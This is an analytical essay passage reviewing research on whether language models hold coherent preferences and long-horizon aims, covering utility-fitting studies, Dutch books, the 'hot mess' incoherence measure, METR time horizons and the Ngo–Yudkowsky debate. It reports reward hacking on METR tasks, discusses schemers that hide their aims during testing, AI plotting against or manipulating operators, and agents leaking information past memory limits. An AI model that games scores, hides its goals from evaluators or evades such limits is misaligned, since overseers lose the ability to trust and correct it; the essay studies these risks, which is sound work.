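A model that must answer "A" or "B" will produce a choice even if it has no preference. When GPT-4o was unsure, it often picked "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that models answer this way when they are indifferent but can't say so. Averaging over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other answers much better. The researchers also found that larger models choose by position less often.

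The reply explains why option order need not spoil the fit, but it doesn't show that the models are indifferent in the sense completeness requires. Someone with a preferential gap, like the owner of the Fabergé egg, might also choose each option equally often if forced to choose. To tell indifference from a preferential gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the even split disappears.

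Decisiveness is therefore weak evidence of completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness differently, counting a model as perfectly complete if it assigns all its probability to the permitted answers. A model can meet that standard just by following the instruction to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and its smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasing and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so the preferences are not just accidents of superficial details in the prompt. However, the utilities cover hundreds of very different outcomes, so they could correlate strongly even if many pairs of outcomes close in value switched order.

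Changing a model's role affects its answers far more than a typing error does. When the researchers told a model that it was a particular politician, it expressed that politician's preferences. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. One network can thus give several fairly coherent sets of answers that conflict with each other, depending on a sentence in the prompt. The utility function in *Utility Engineering* describes a model in its default role as an assistant and may not describe the same model in another role.

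### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of answers shows much. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each. In an invented example, a model that prefers cleaning up a river to building a museum should also prefer a more thorough clean-up to the museum. If it prefers the thorough clean-up to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to the museum, and the museum to the thorough clean-up, its preferences form a cycle like the coffee drinker's.

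The researchers turned each statement into a ladder of seven versions. One AI model wrote the ladders, another model and human reviewers checked them, and the researchers kept 100. Each of 16 model configurations then chose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and comparison statement if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

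On average, the models passed only 59.5% of the time. They knew which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
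| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but made little difference to two of the others and made GLM-4.5 worse. Size did not predict the results. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and with reasoning it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that companies often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

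The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on the ladder means failure. If the six steps were independent, a model that got each one right 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time. Still, the models' choices mostly rose with the quality of the outcome, so most of the inconsistency is between neighbouring versions. That may be why Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any cycles among outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids.

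A model can also score well by being insensitive to how well a task is done. If it always chooses the river, however badly someone cleans it, its choices never show a dip. That may be reasonable if the museum matters very little to the model, but it can also mean that the model is ignoring how well the river is cleaned. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices were also the least likely to show a statistically reliable rise along the ladder.

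Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models passed 68% of the time on life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. If so, these inconsistencies are more than random error, and making models more capable in general may not remove them.

The two studies disagree more about whether consistency increases with capability than about how consistent models are. Mazeika and colleagues found that it does increase across many models, the strongest of which date from 2024. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend among newer models, but they tested few models of different sizes from the same family. Other results suggest that the kind of training matters too. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that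 ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally had transitive preferences, and that only versions Meta had trained further to chat and follow instructions violated transitivity.

### Reasoning and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave several families of models batteries of choices and measured how often the answers satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Violations were widespread, but models that reasoned before answering were consistently more likely to comply. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and excluded those models from their utility estimates.

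They then studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. It took a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble's average payout was higher. For example, it would turn down a certain $5 for a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Unlike most people, it also took stated probabilities at face value and gave losses barely more weight than equal gains. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, and expected utility theory rules out a general preference for known odds.

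This looks like a model becoming an expected utility maximiser as it thinks, but it could also be a model recognising a textbook problem and working out the answer. One of the published reasoning traces supports the second reading. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, a larger Qwen model reasoned at length about whether the user was testing its understanding that an AI can't receive money. It concluded that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent", but then answered $30. A money-maximiser would give the same answer, but the model's reasoning was mostly about what the questioner expected.

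Tak and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to act out certain emotions. It almost never gambled when acting afraid, but gambled even at unfavourable odds when acting angry. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so, as with the simulated politicians, its preferences changed a great deal but remained fairly consistent with each other. Reasoning can make a model's choices coherent within a role without giving it preferences that persist across roles.

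### Dutch books and exact tests

Inconsistent answers matter more if someone can profit from them. The economist Isaiah Andrews describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who showed that language models can be exploited this way. They used the models' intransitive preferences to build money pumps, and the models' incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. They also explored ways of correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

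Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events constructed from stock-market data, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The person in Yudkowsky's essay who gave heads 60% and tails 70%, for example, could lose 15 cents for every dollar staked. They found substantial incoherence in the models' forecasts, which grew as the logical relations between events became richer. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

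*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains how to make such tests exact. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over every possible gamble, which no questionnaire can cover, so the paper uses theorems about finite sets of answers. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, exists against it. Sydney Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits all of a model's purchases unless they contradict each other. For example, the model might buy basket X when it could have afforded Y, and later buy Y when X would have cost less. A contradiction can also run through a longer chain of baskets.

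If a model passes one of these tests, its answers fully meet the corresponding standard of rationality. The tests don't need correct answers, so researchers can generate them in huge numbers. Most of the measures also show how large a violation is. Andrews points out that nobody seems to have applied the most demanding of his three tests to language models. It would check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's choices under uncertainty.

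An easy test can still make a model look very coherent. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's purchases scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency, better than people in similar experiments. But the model chose between only two goods, with relatively few budgets. Andrews recommends assigning a model one role and testing its consistency within it, because it isn't clear that a model should make the same choices in different roles.

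He also proposes penalising violations during training, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders in the same way. If developers do this, models may become coherent whether or not intelligence alone would make them so. Andrews stresses that the penalties don't determine what a model pursues, so its beliefs and utility function could fit together perfectly and both be terrible.

The best evidence that coherence arises without anyone aiming at it comes from forecasting. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, and that Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast real events made its forecasts more consistent, even though they did not reward consistency. This resembles the process Yudkowsky describes, but here the pressure towards consistency comes from facts about the world. When a model's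 forecasts contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, and rewarding accuracy tends to correct it. But when a model ranks a river above a museum on one occasion and below it on another, there is no fact about the world to correct it.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues, to the contrary, that no amount of progress will make a pure language model fully coherent. It claims that any system that works by predicting the next word must give incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences, so someone could always exploit it. Even if this is correct, a model could still become approximately coherent, which is all Yudkowsky expects. Its mistakes could be too small or too rare to matter, even if it remained exploitable in principle.

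### From answers to actions

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between policies and between lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

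A panel of AI judges that weren't told which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better.

When the imaginary sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse than when there was no sponsor, winning only 40.5% of the comparisons. The stated consequences of the work can therefore affect its quality, though a model might still fail to respond to a sponsor because it treats it as make-believe. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than the pursuit of a ranked goal. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation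 advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

A good fit to a utility function shows that a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not that the model acts on them elsewhere. It is even weaker evidence that the model wants things in Soares's sense. Inconsistent answers also don't show that a model would be ineffective at a job, since a model can be undecided about religion and still write excellent software. Some inconsistent answers don't concern the model's own preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a particular person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the replies.

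Models look more coherent when a task supplies the goal. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to accept contracts they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. Andrews, however, cites research by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

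A more direct approach is to look for goals in behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project that Ngo mentored, treated a policy as goal-directed if it was much more likely to come from optimising some reward than from choosing actions at random:

G(policy) = P(policy, given a random reward to optimise) / P(policy, given random choice).

They also compared rewards spread over many states with rewards in only a few, since doing well with few rewards requires looking further ahead. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the policies that scored higher kept more states within reach and were less likely to stay in place. Wentworth's theorem leads to a similar conclusion about an agent that never moves.

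This measure avoids Shah's objection that some utility function fits any behaviour, because it measures how much better optimisation explains the behaviour than chance does. Xu and Rivera's extension to language models is less informative. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B to predict either every token of a text or only a few, and showed that a classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activity. That may reveal how a model was trained, but it doesn't show whether the model pursues any goal when given a task.

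## Do more capable models hold to one aim for longer?

A model could state the same preferences every time someone asked and still lose track of a job after an hour. Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that pursues one aim for as long as its plan takes, so models' behaviour on long tasks matters more to the dispute than their answers to a questionnaire. Some researchers have found that models' mistakes become more random the longer the models work, while others have found that models can complete increasingly long tasks.

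### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thought that fears of misaligned superintelligence assume an AI will become "supercoherent" as it gets smarter, meaning far more consistent than any person or institution. He saw little sign of this. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. When a language model does something unexpected, the cause is hardly ever some other clear goal. More often, it is a detail of the wording or the random seed.

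To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and who all had a doctorate or were working towards one. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked these six how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess of self-undermining behaviour. He didn't tell anyone his hypothesis.

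Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the smarter one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The judges also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed its weaknesses. It collected the subjective opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. People may also mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones, so a crow might only seem less coherent than a sea anemone because we can't follow its reasons. And the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, if very intelligent entities use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

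He also pointed out that an agent can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treated effective capability as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while a smarter agent with a capability of 1,000 that applies a fifth of it coherently has 200. So even if the survey is right about coherence, smarter agents aren't necessarily less able to get what they want.

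### Splitting a model's errors in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, who by then worked at Anthropic, was one of them. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. In squared-error form,

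error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, and the squared-error version gave similar results.

The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, but not how many. Take two invented models:

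| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Model B has less bias, less variance and a third of the total error. It still counts as twice as incoherent, because variance makes up a larger share of its error.

The formula has an odd consequence for tasks that a model can only pass or fail. Suppose a model's code passes a certain software test with probability p. Its squared bias is then (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence on that test is

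p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)² + p(1 − p)) = p.

A model that always fails the test scores 0 for incoherence, and one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9. Over many tests, the score is the average pass rate, with more weight on the tests the model fails more often. High incoherence on such tasks therefore means that the model usually passes the tests it sometimes fails.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

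Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, a general-knowledge exam, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would mind being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts at each.

On every kind of task, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the increase was almost the same for small and large versions, although the large ones got more answers right. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much more incoherent. Changing a model's settings to allow more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence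 in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker than the increase that came with longer reasoning.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy exam questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as inconsistent as the smaller models' or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

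Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers averaged and leaves the bias unchanged. If we averaged four of model B's answers, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 and its incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But averaging is often impossible outside an exam, because an agent may take actions it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

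### Models trained to walk downhill

The researchers also tested whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking many small steps downhill. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position. The transformers were tiny, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. After training, each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying only on its own predictions.

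Incoherence rose as the walks went on. Larger transformers finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to keep up a long, coherent sequence of actions.

This experiment bears more directly on the dispute than the exam questions do, because it separates knowing where to go from being able to get there. But every training example led to the same point, so the transformers had no wrong goal to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that training which rewards one goal will produce a different, related goal, and that could not happen here. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection to *The Hot Mess of AI*. The small transformers missed the bottom of the bowl because they were bad at getting there, which nobody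 would call misalignment. A commenter replied that the result is still some evidence that models learn the right targets before they become good general optimisers, but that evidence is weak if the models had no other target to learn.

### Objections and replies

The critic's main complaint was that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by the formula, yet it would hardly ever make a mistake, and the critic saw no reason to conclude that it would not coherently pursue goals of its own. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be much better than the reverse, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies of it and over time.

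The critic worried about deceptive schemers, meaning AIs that hide their aims until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein replied that scheming counts as bias, since a schemer consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts, but during testing it gives the answers researchers want. They would see only its random mistakes and would score it as incoherent and harmless, so his reply works only if the tests bring out the model's goals.

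Task difficulty is another problem. One commenter thought the main finding was obvious, because models slip more often on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect a consistent wrong goal to show up more often too, so the random share of the error has to rise. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question was supposed to control for difficulty. But another critic argued that longer attempts would end in more varied answers whoever was reasoning, because a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while a long argument can be made for several. If so, length and incoherence would still be correlated, but we couldn't infer that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

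Another objection is that the measure pools several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for a fact it could have found by asking one question, or understand the situation fully and choose badly. Only the first is a failure to hold on to an aim. The critic who distinguished these failures proposed repeating the instruction just before the agent's decision, to see whether the failure disappears, and giving the agent a way to ask for more information. They expected lost instructions to explain most of the rise in incoherence with length, and reported seeing them regularly when using Claude to write software, but had not run the tests.

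The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. In the same reply, the researcher said the team had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in long-term aims, because an AI that competently pursued a different wrong goal to the end of every attempt would have an incoherence close to 1. One commenter doubted that such an AI would be stable, since an AI that forgets its goal between attempts may also forget it halfway through one.

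An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* claimed that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised one claims only that their failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the original post, which he called sloppy, but he still expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments will.

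In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues still suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But they say a model might very consistently pursue bad goals that its developers rewarded by mistake.

### The growing length of tasks

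A model that lost track of its aim during long tasks could not complete them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the model's 50% time horizon. METR runs each model six times on each of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

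These horizons have grown quickly. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) puts them at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's data since 2023 fit a doubling time of about 129 days.

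METR's time horizons are evidence about holding to an aim because METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that kept forgetting its purpose would fail at such a task. But the agents usually work several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has stuck to anything for 12 hours.

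The exact figures are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and its researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The general trend looks more reliable, since most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error when METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks.

Metavert reports that METR reviewed the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. A model that scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring has not done the task, but it may have pursued the score with great persistence. Hägele and colleagues excluded this kind of failure from their prediction of industrial accidents.

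A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that it does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's older set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

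The tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real jobs: software scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few punish mistakes. The last difference matters most here, because Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to build up when an agent can't undo what it has done. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

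In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He finds that models are improving on real research, but much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

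### How longer tasks and messier errors fit together

A model can hold to an aim for longer without its remaining mistakes becoming any more consistent. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining its task at each step has about an even chance of getting through 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If its developers halve the risk to 0.5%, it has the same chance of getting through about 138 steps. Its horizon has doubled, but its failures are still random.

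Real models don't fail quite like this. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, the formula of Hägele and colleagues gives an incoherence of at most about 0.17, so most of its error on these tasks was consistent. On the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 more likely lacked some skill they required than had a goal of its own, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

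A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguishes relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well the parts of a mind work together compared with how well they could, and absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things for a task. A company with ten employees may have more relative coherence than Google does today, but Google has far more absolute coherence. The commenter adds that a nematode worm may have more relative coherence than a human, but the human would be a much worse neighbour for an emerging civilisation of orcas. Sohl-Dickstein's judges were probably ranking relative coherence, while METR's long tasks require absolute coherence. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on absolute coherence, because a plan can succeed despite much internal waste.

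### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021

Ngo imagined an AI scientist that reasoned powerfully for hours or days and then forgot what it was doing. For a while, models resembled this. GPT-4 could answer exam questions on a huge range of subjects, but METR gave it a horizon of only a few minutes on software tasks. Understanding had arrived well before persistence, as Ngo thought it might. The gap then shrank rapidly because developers trained models to carry out long tasks. In 2026, the longest horizons METR could measure reliably were a matter of hours, close to the lower end of what Ngo had imagined. But models' success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than suddenly at some limit, and nobody has established how many of the failures are due to forgetting.

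He also expected that an AI could go far beyond humans in mathematics without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that agency would probably make such a system harder to build. By 2026, though, the strongest mathematical models were also general agents that could write software and use computers for long stretches. This may be evidence that mathematical ability and agency are inherently linked, but companies also had commercial reasons to combine them. Customers will pay more for a model that can do many jobs, and a company that has paid for one enormous network will naturally train it on mathematics, programming and tool use together.

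Testing whether the abilities had to come together would require spending as much on a model that learned only mathematics. If it did equally well at mathematics and was helpless at everything else, Ngo would be right that they can be separated. If it did much worse, that would support Yudkowsky, but only about the ability to act in the world, which is different from having goals there.

Yudkowsky suspected that adding layers to a system like GPT-3 would not be enough to produce AGI. Developers never tested size alone, because they also changed the training. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after the training that taught them to reason at length, and found that accuracy rose more steeply with size after it. They think scale and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, multiply each other's effects. Marcus gives much of the credit for recent progress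 to tools outside the network, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work. So Yudkowsky may have been right that size alone would not suffice, but he saw transformers as collections of shallow patterns, and transformers with this extra training have gone much further than that description suggests. He would also worry about this training, because he expects rewarding results to produce minds that search for outcomes.

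Yudkowsky's expectation that skills generalise together has held up fairly well. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software. But time horizons differed greatly between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So Ngo's hope for an AI much better at science than at taking over the world remains possible. Yudkowsky's example of generalisation was a system that could drive blue cars after training only on red ones, but developers were training their models in many of these fields at the same time. The similar growth therefore doesn't prove that learning one skill brought the others with it.

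## Could a superintelligence be built without broad coherence?

Yudkowsky thinks people could in principle build a superintelligence that wasn't coherent over outcomes in the world at large, but that training won't produce one by default. Someone would have to work out how to build it before a less careful developer built a coherent one. He wrote in a comment on Ngo's summary that "the work of surviving may look like doing hard nondefault things". Ngo thinks it may take much less work, because limited coherence could be the default across a useful range of capabilities above human level if training doesn't reward an AI for achieving goals in the physical world.

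Both views allow for a design that helps. In 2021 the two men discussed training an AI to obey and limiting what it knows about, how long it remembers and which situations it plans for. Philosophers have since made more precise proposals for AIs that keep to fixed prohibitions and for AIs that have no preference about when their operators shut them down.

### An engineer that knows nothing about people

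One design is an AI that is superhuman at designing molecular machines but never learns about people. Yudkowsky compared it to a beaver and counted it among the more plausible miracles. Its engineering ability would come from an enormous number of shallow patterns, without any grasp of the larger picture that includes humans. He refused to treat this as a plan because he expected, from his understanding of minds, that training wouldn't go this way, and he didn't think that expecting to die entitles anyone to start believing in a particular miracle.

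He did suggest how developers might make it more likely. An AI learns about minds when it has to predict how others will act, as it does when predicting human text, much of which people wrote while thinking about other people. It could also learn about minds from games with other artificial agents. A developer who wanted an AI that could do engineering but was ignorant of people would leave out both. That rules out today's language models, which learned from vast amounts of human writing, and favours systems more like AlphaFold 2.

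In a comment to Tallinn later that month, Yudkowsky raised two problems with relying on an AI that generalises less than humans do. First, its safety training would also generalise less. Developers can safely label good and bad behaviour only while the AI is weak, but they need the lesson to carry over to situations where a mistake would kill them. Second, the AI would need huge amounts of data, and simulating the real world for nanoengineering takes too much computation. Since the AI couldn't practise on a trillion simulated attempts, Yudkowsky strongly suspected it would have to imagine how untried designs would behave, which takes more than shallow patterns. This second objection depends on data being scarce. AlphaFold 2 didn't need a perfect simulation of proteins because biologists had spent decades measuring their structures.

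An AI built for engineering could still be dangerous even if it were bad at modelling others. Yudkowsky imagined one that was superhuman at engineering but worse than a chimpanzee at predicting how others would react to its actions. He expected that, by default, it would plot openly against its operators. They could train it to stop, but he expected it to start again once it worked on harder problems.

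An AI with no concept of people couldn't plot against them, but it also couldn't check that its machines left them unharmed. Machines that melt GPUs in the open air will come into contact with many people, so the operators would have to describe in chemical terms everything the machines must leave alone.

### An agent with a short memory

Developers could build something like Ngo's forgetful scientist by limiting how far back an AI can attend. Yudkowsky endorsed this only as a partial measure. One of his reasons was that information about earlier events can leak past the limit.

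Suppose an AI runs laboratory experiments and remembers only the last hour. If it always leaves the samples for the next experiment at the left end of the bench, it can carry on a series for a month without remembering that it began one. Nobody has to teach it to leave itself such messages, because training that rewards finished experiments will favour any habit that helps with the next hour's work. Yudkowsky thought developers might sometimes get away with letting information leak past the memory limit like this, depending on how much superintelligence they were using elsewhere.

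Yudkowsky later distinguished several kinds of system for Tallinn. The simplest only repeats behaviour that worked before, so if it trained over short periods, it may act only over short periods. A more capable system can imagine actions that nobody has tried, and a still more capable one can imagine plans that extend over a long time. He saw the step from repetition to imagination as sharp, but he didn't say that about the step to longer plans. If he is right, a short memory protects people well from a system that only repeats past behaviour, but much less well once the system can invent new actions.

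Developers could also divide a long project into short jobs and have people carry the results from one job to the next. Soares anticipated this reply in his notes on the dialogue, where he wrote that a loop in which an AI and humans keep revising a plan together is itself a plan, and that if it works, it probably still has the features that make plans dangerous. But the loop gives people regular chances to stop, though how useful these are depends on whether people understand the results they are carrying.

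### A planner for imaginary situations

Yudkowsky granted that Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations would be somewhat safer than an ordinary planner, but he doubted that training would produce it. Rewarding an AI for planning in hypothetical situations may not make it care only about those situations, just as evolution did not produce creatures that care only about their genetic fitness. A plan that would kill or manipulate the operators in a hypothetical situation might also kill or manipulate the real operators who read it.

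The planner also becomes dangerous as soon as someone describes the real world to it, even if nothing inside it changes. Yudkowsky didn't think having people carry out the plan would help. If a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, he said, having humans retype the DNA sequence into an email is no safer than letting the AI send it to the laboratory itself.

Ngo tried to reduce the danger by letting only the broad outline of each plan through. He thought of a plan as having one component that helps whoever carries it out and another that works against them. He didn't think anyone could separate the two, but he hoped training could make the helpful one much larger. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good. An AI has no reason to divide its plans as we would. The malfunctioning time machine doesn't distinguish between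 making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby, because both are outputs that lead to more paperclips.

Ngo also foresaw that if people trained the planner by rewarding plans that looked good to them, it might learn to write plans that win approval instead of plans that work. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would still be steering towards an outcome, namely humans pressing "approve".

An imaginary situation can still offer some protection if it differs from ours only in the people involved. Suppose we ask the planner for an enzyme that breaks down plastic on an uninhabited planet with Earth's chemistry. The enzyme should work here too, and the plan would not need to include deceiving laboratory staff, because the planet has none. But nothing in the task would require the enzyme to be harmless to humans. The design also suits engineering far better than politics, because a plan to outwit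 a hostile government would require an imaginary world with a government much like the real one, and the protection would disappear.

### Obedience and paperclips

Yudkowsky rejected Ngo's suggestion that obedience is as plausible a goal for a mind as making paperclips. He thought the paperclip goal would be much easier to train, even if developers could magically give an AI any simple desire. He began his explanation by saying that people write unwieldy books of regulations because they don't trust bureaucrats to reason honestly about how to reach a goal.

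Ngo accepted that rules can't replace the search for good actions, and said he had meant only that a rule such as obedience might be as natural a top-level goal as an outcome. He and Yudkowsky agreed that next time they might discuss why Yudkowsky found obedience a less natural goal than paperclips. But Ngo opened the second session by suggesting a different starting point, and Yudkowsky did not finish explaining this in that session.

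The argument about regulations therefore doesn't refute the narrower claim. A good assistant who does whatever her employer asks uses all her general intelligence to work out what each request requires, rather than following an enormous rulebook.

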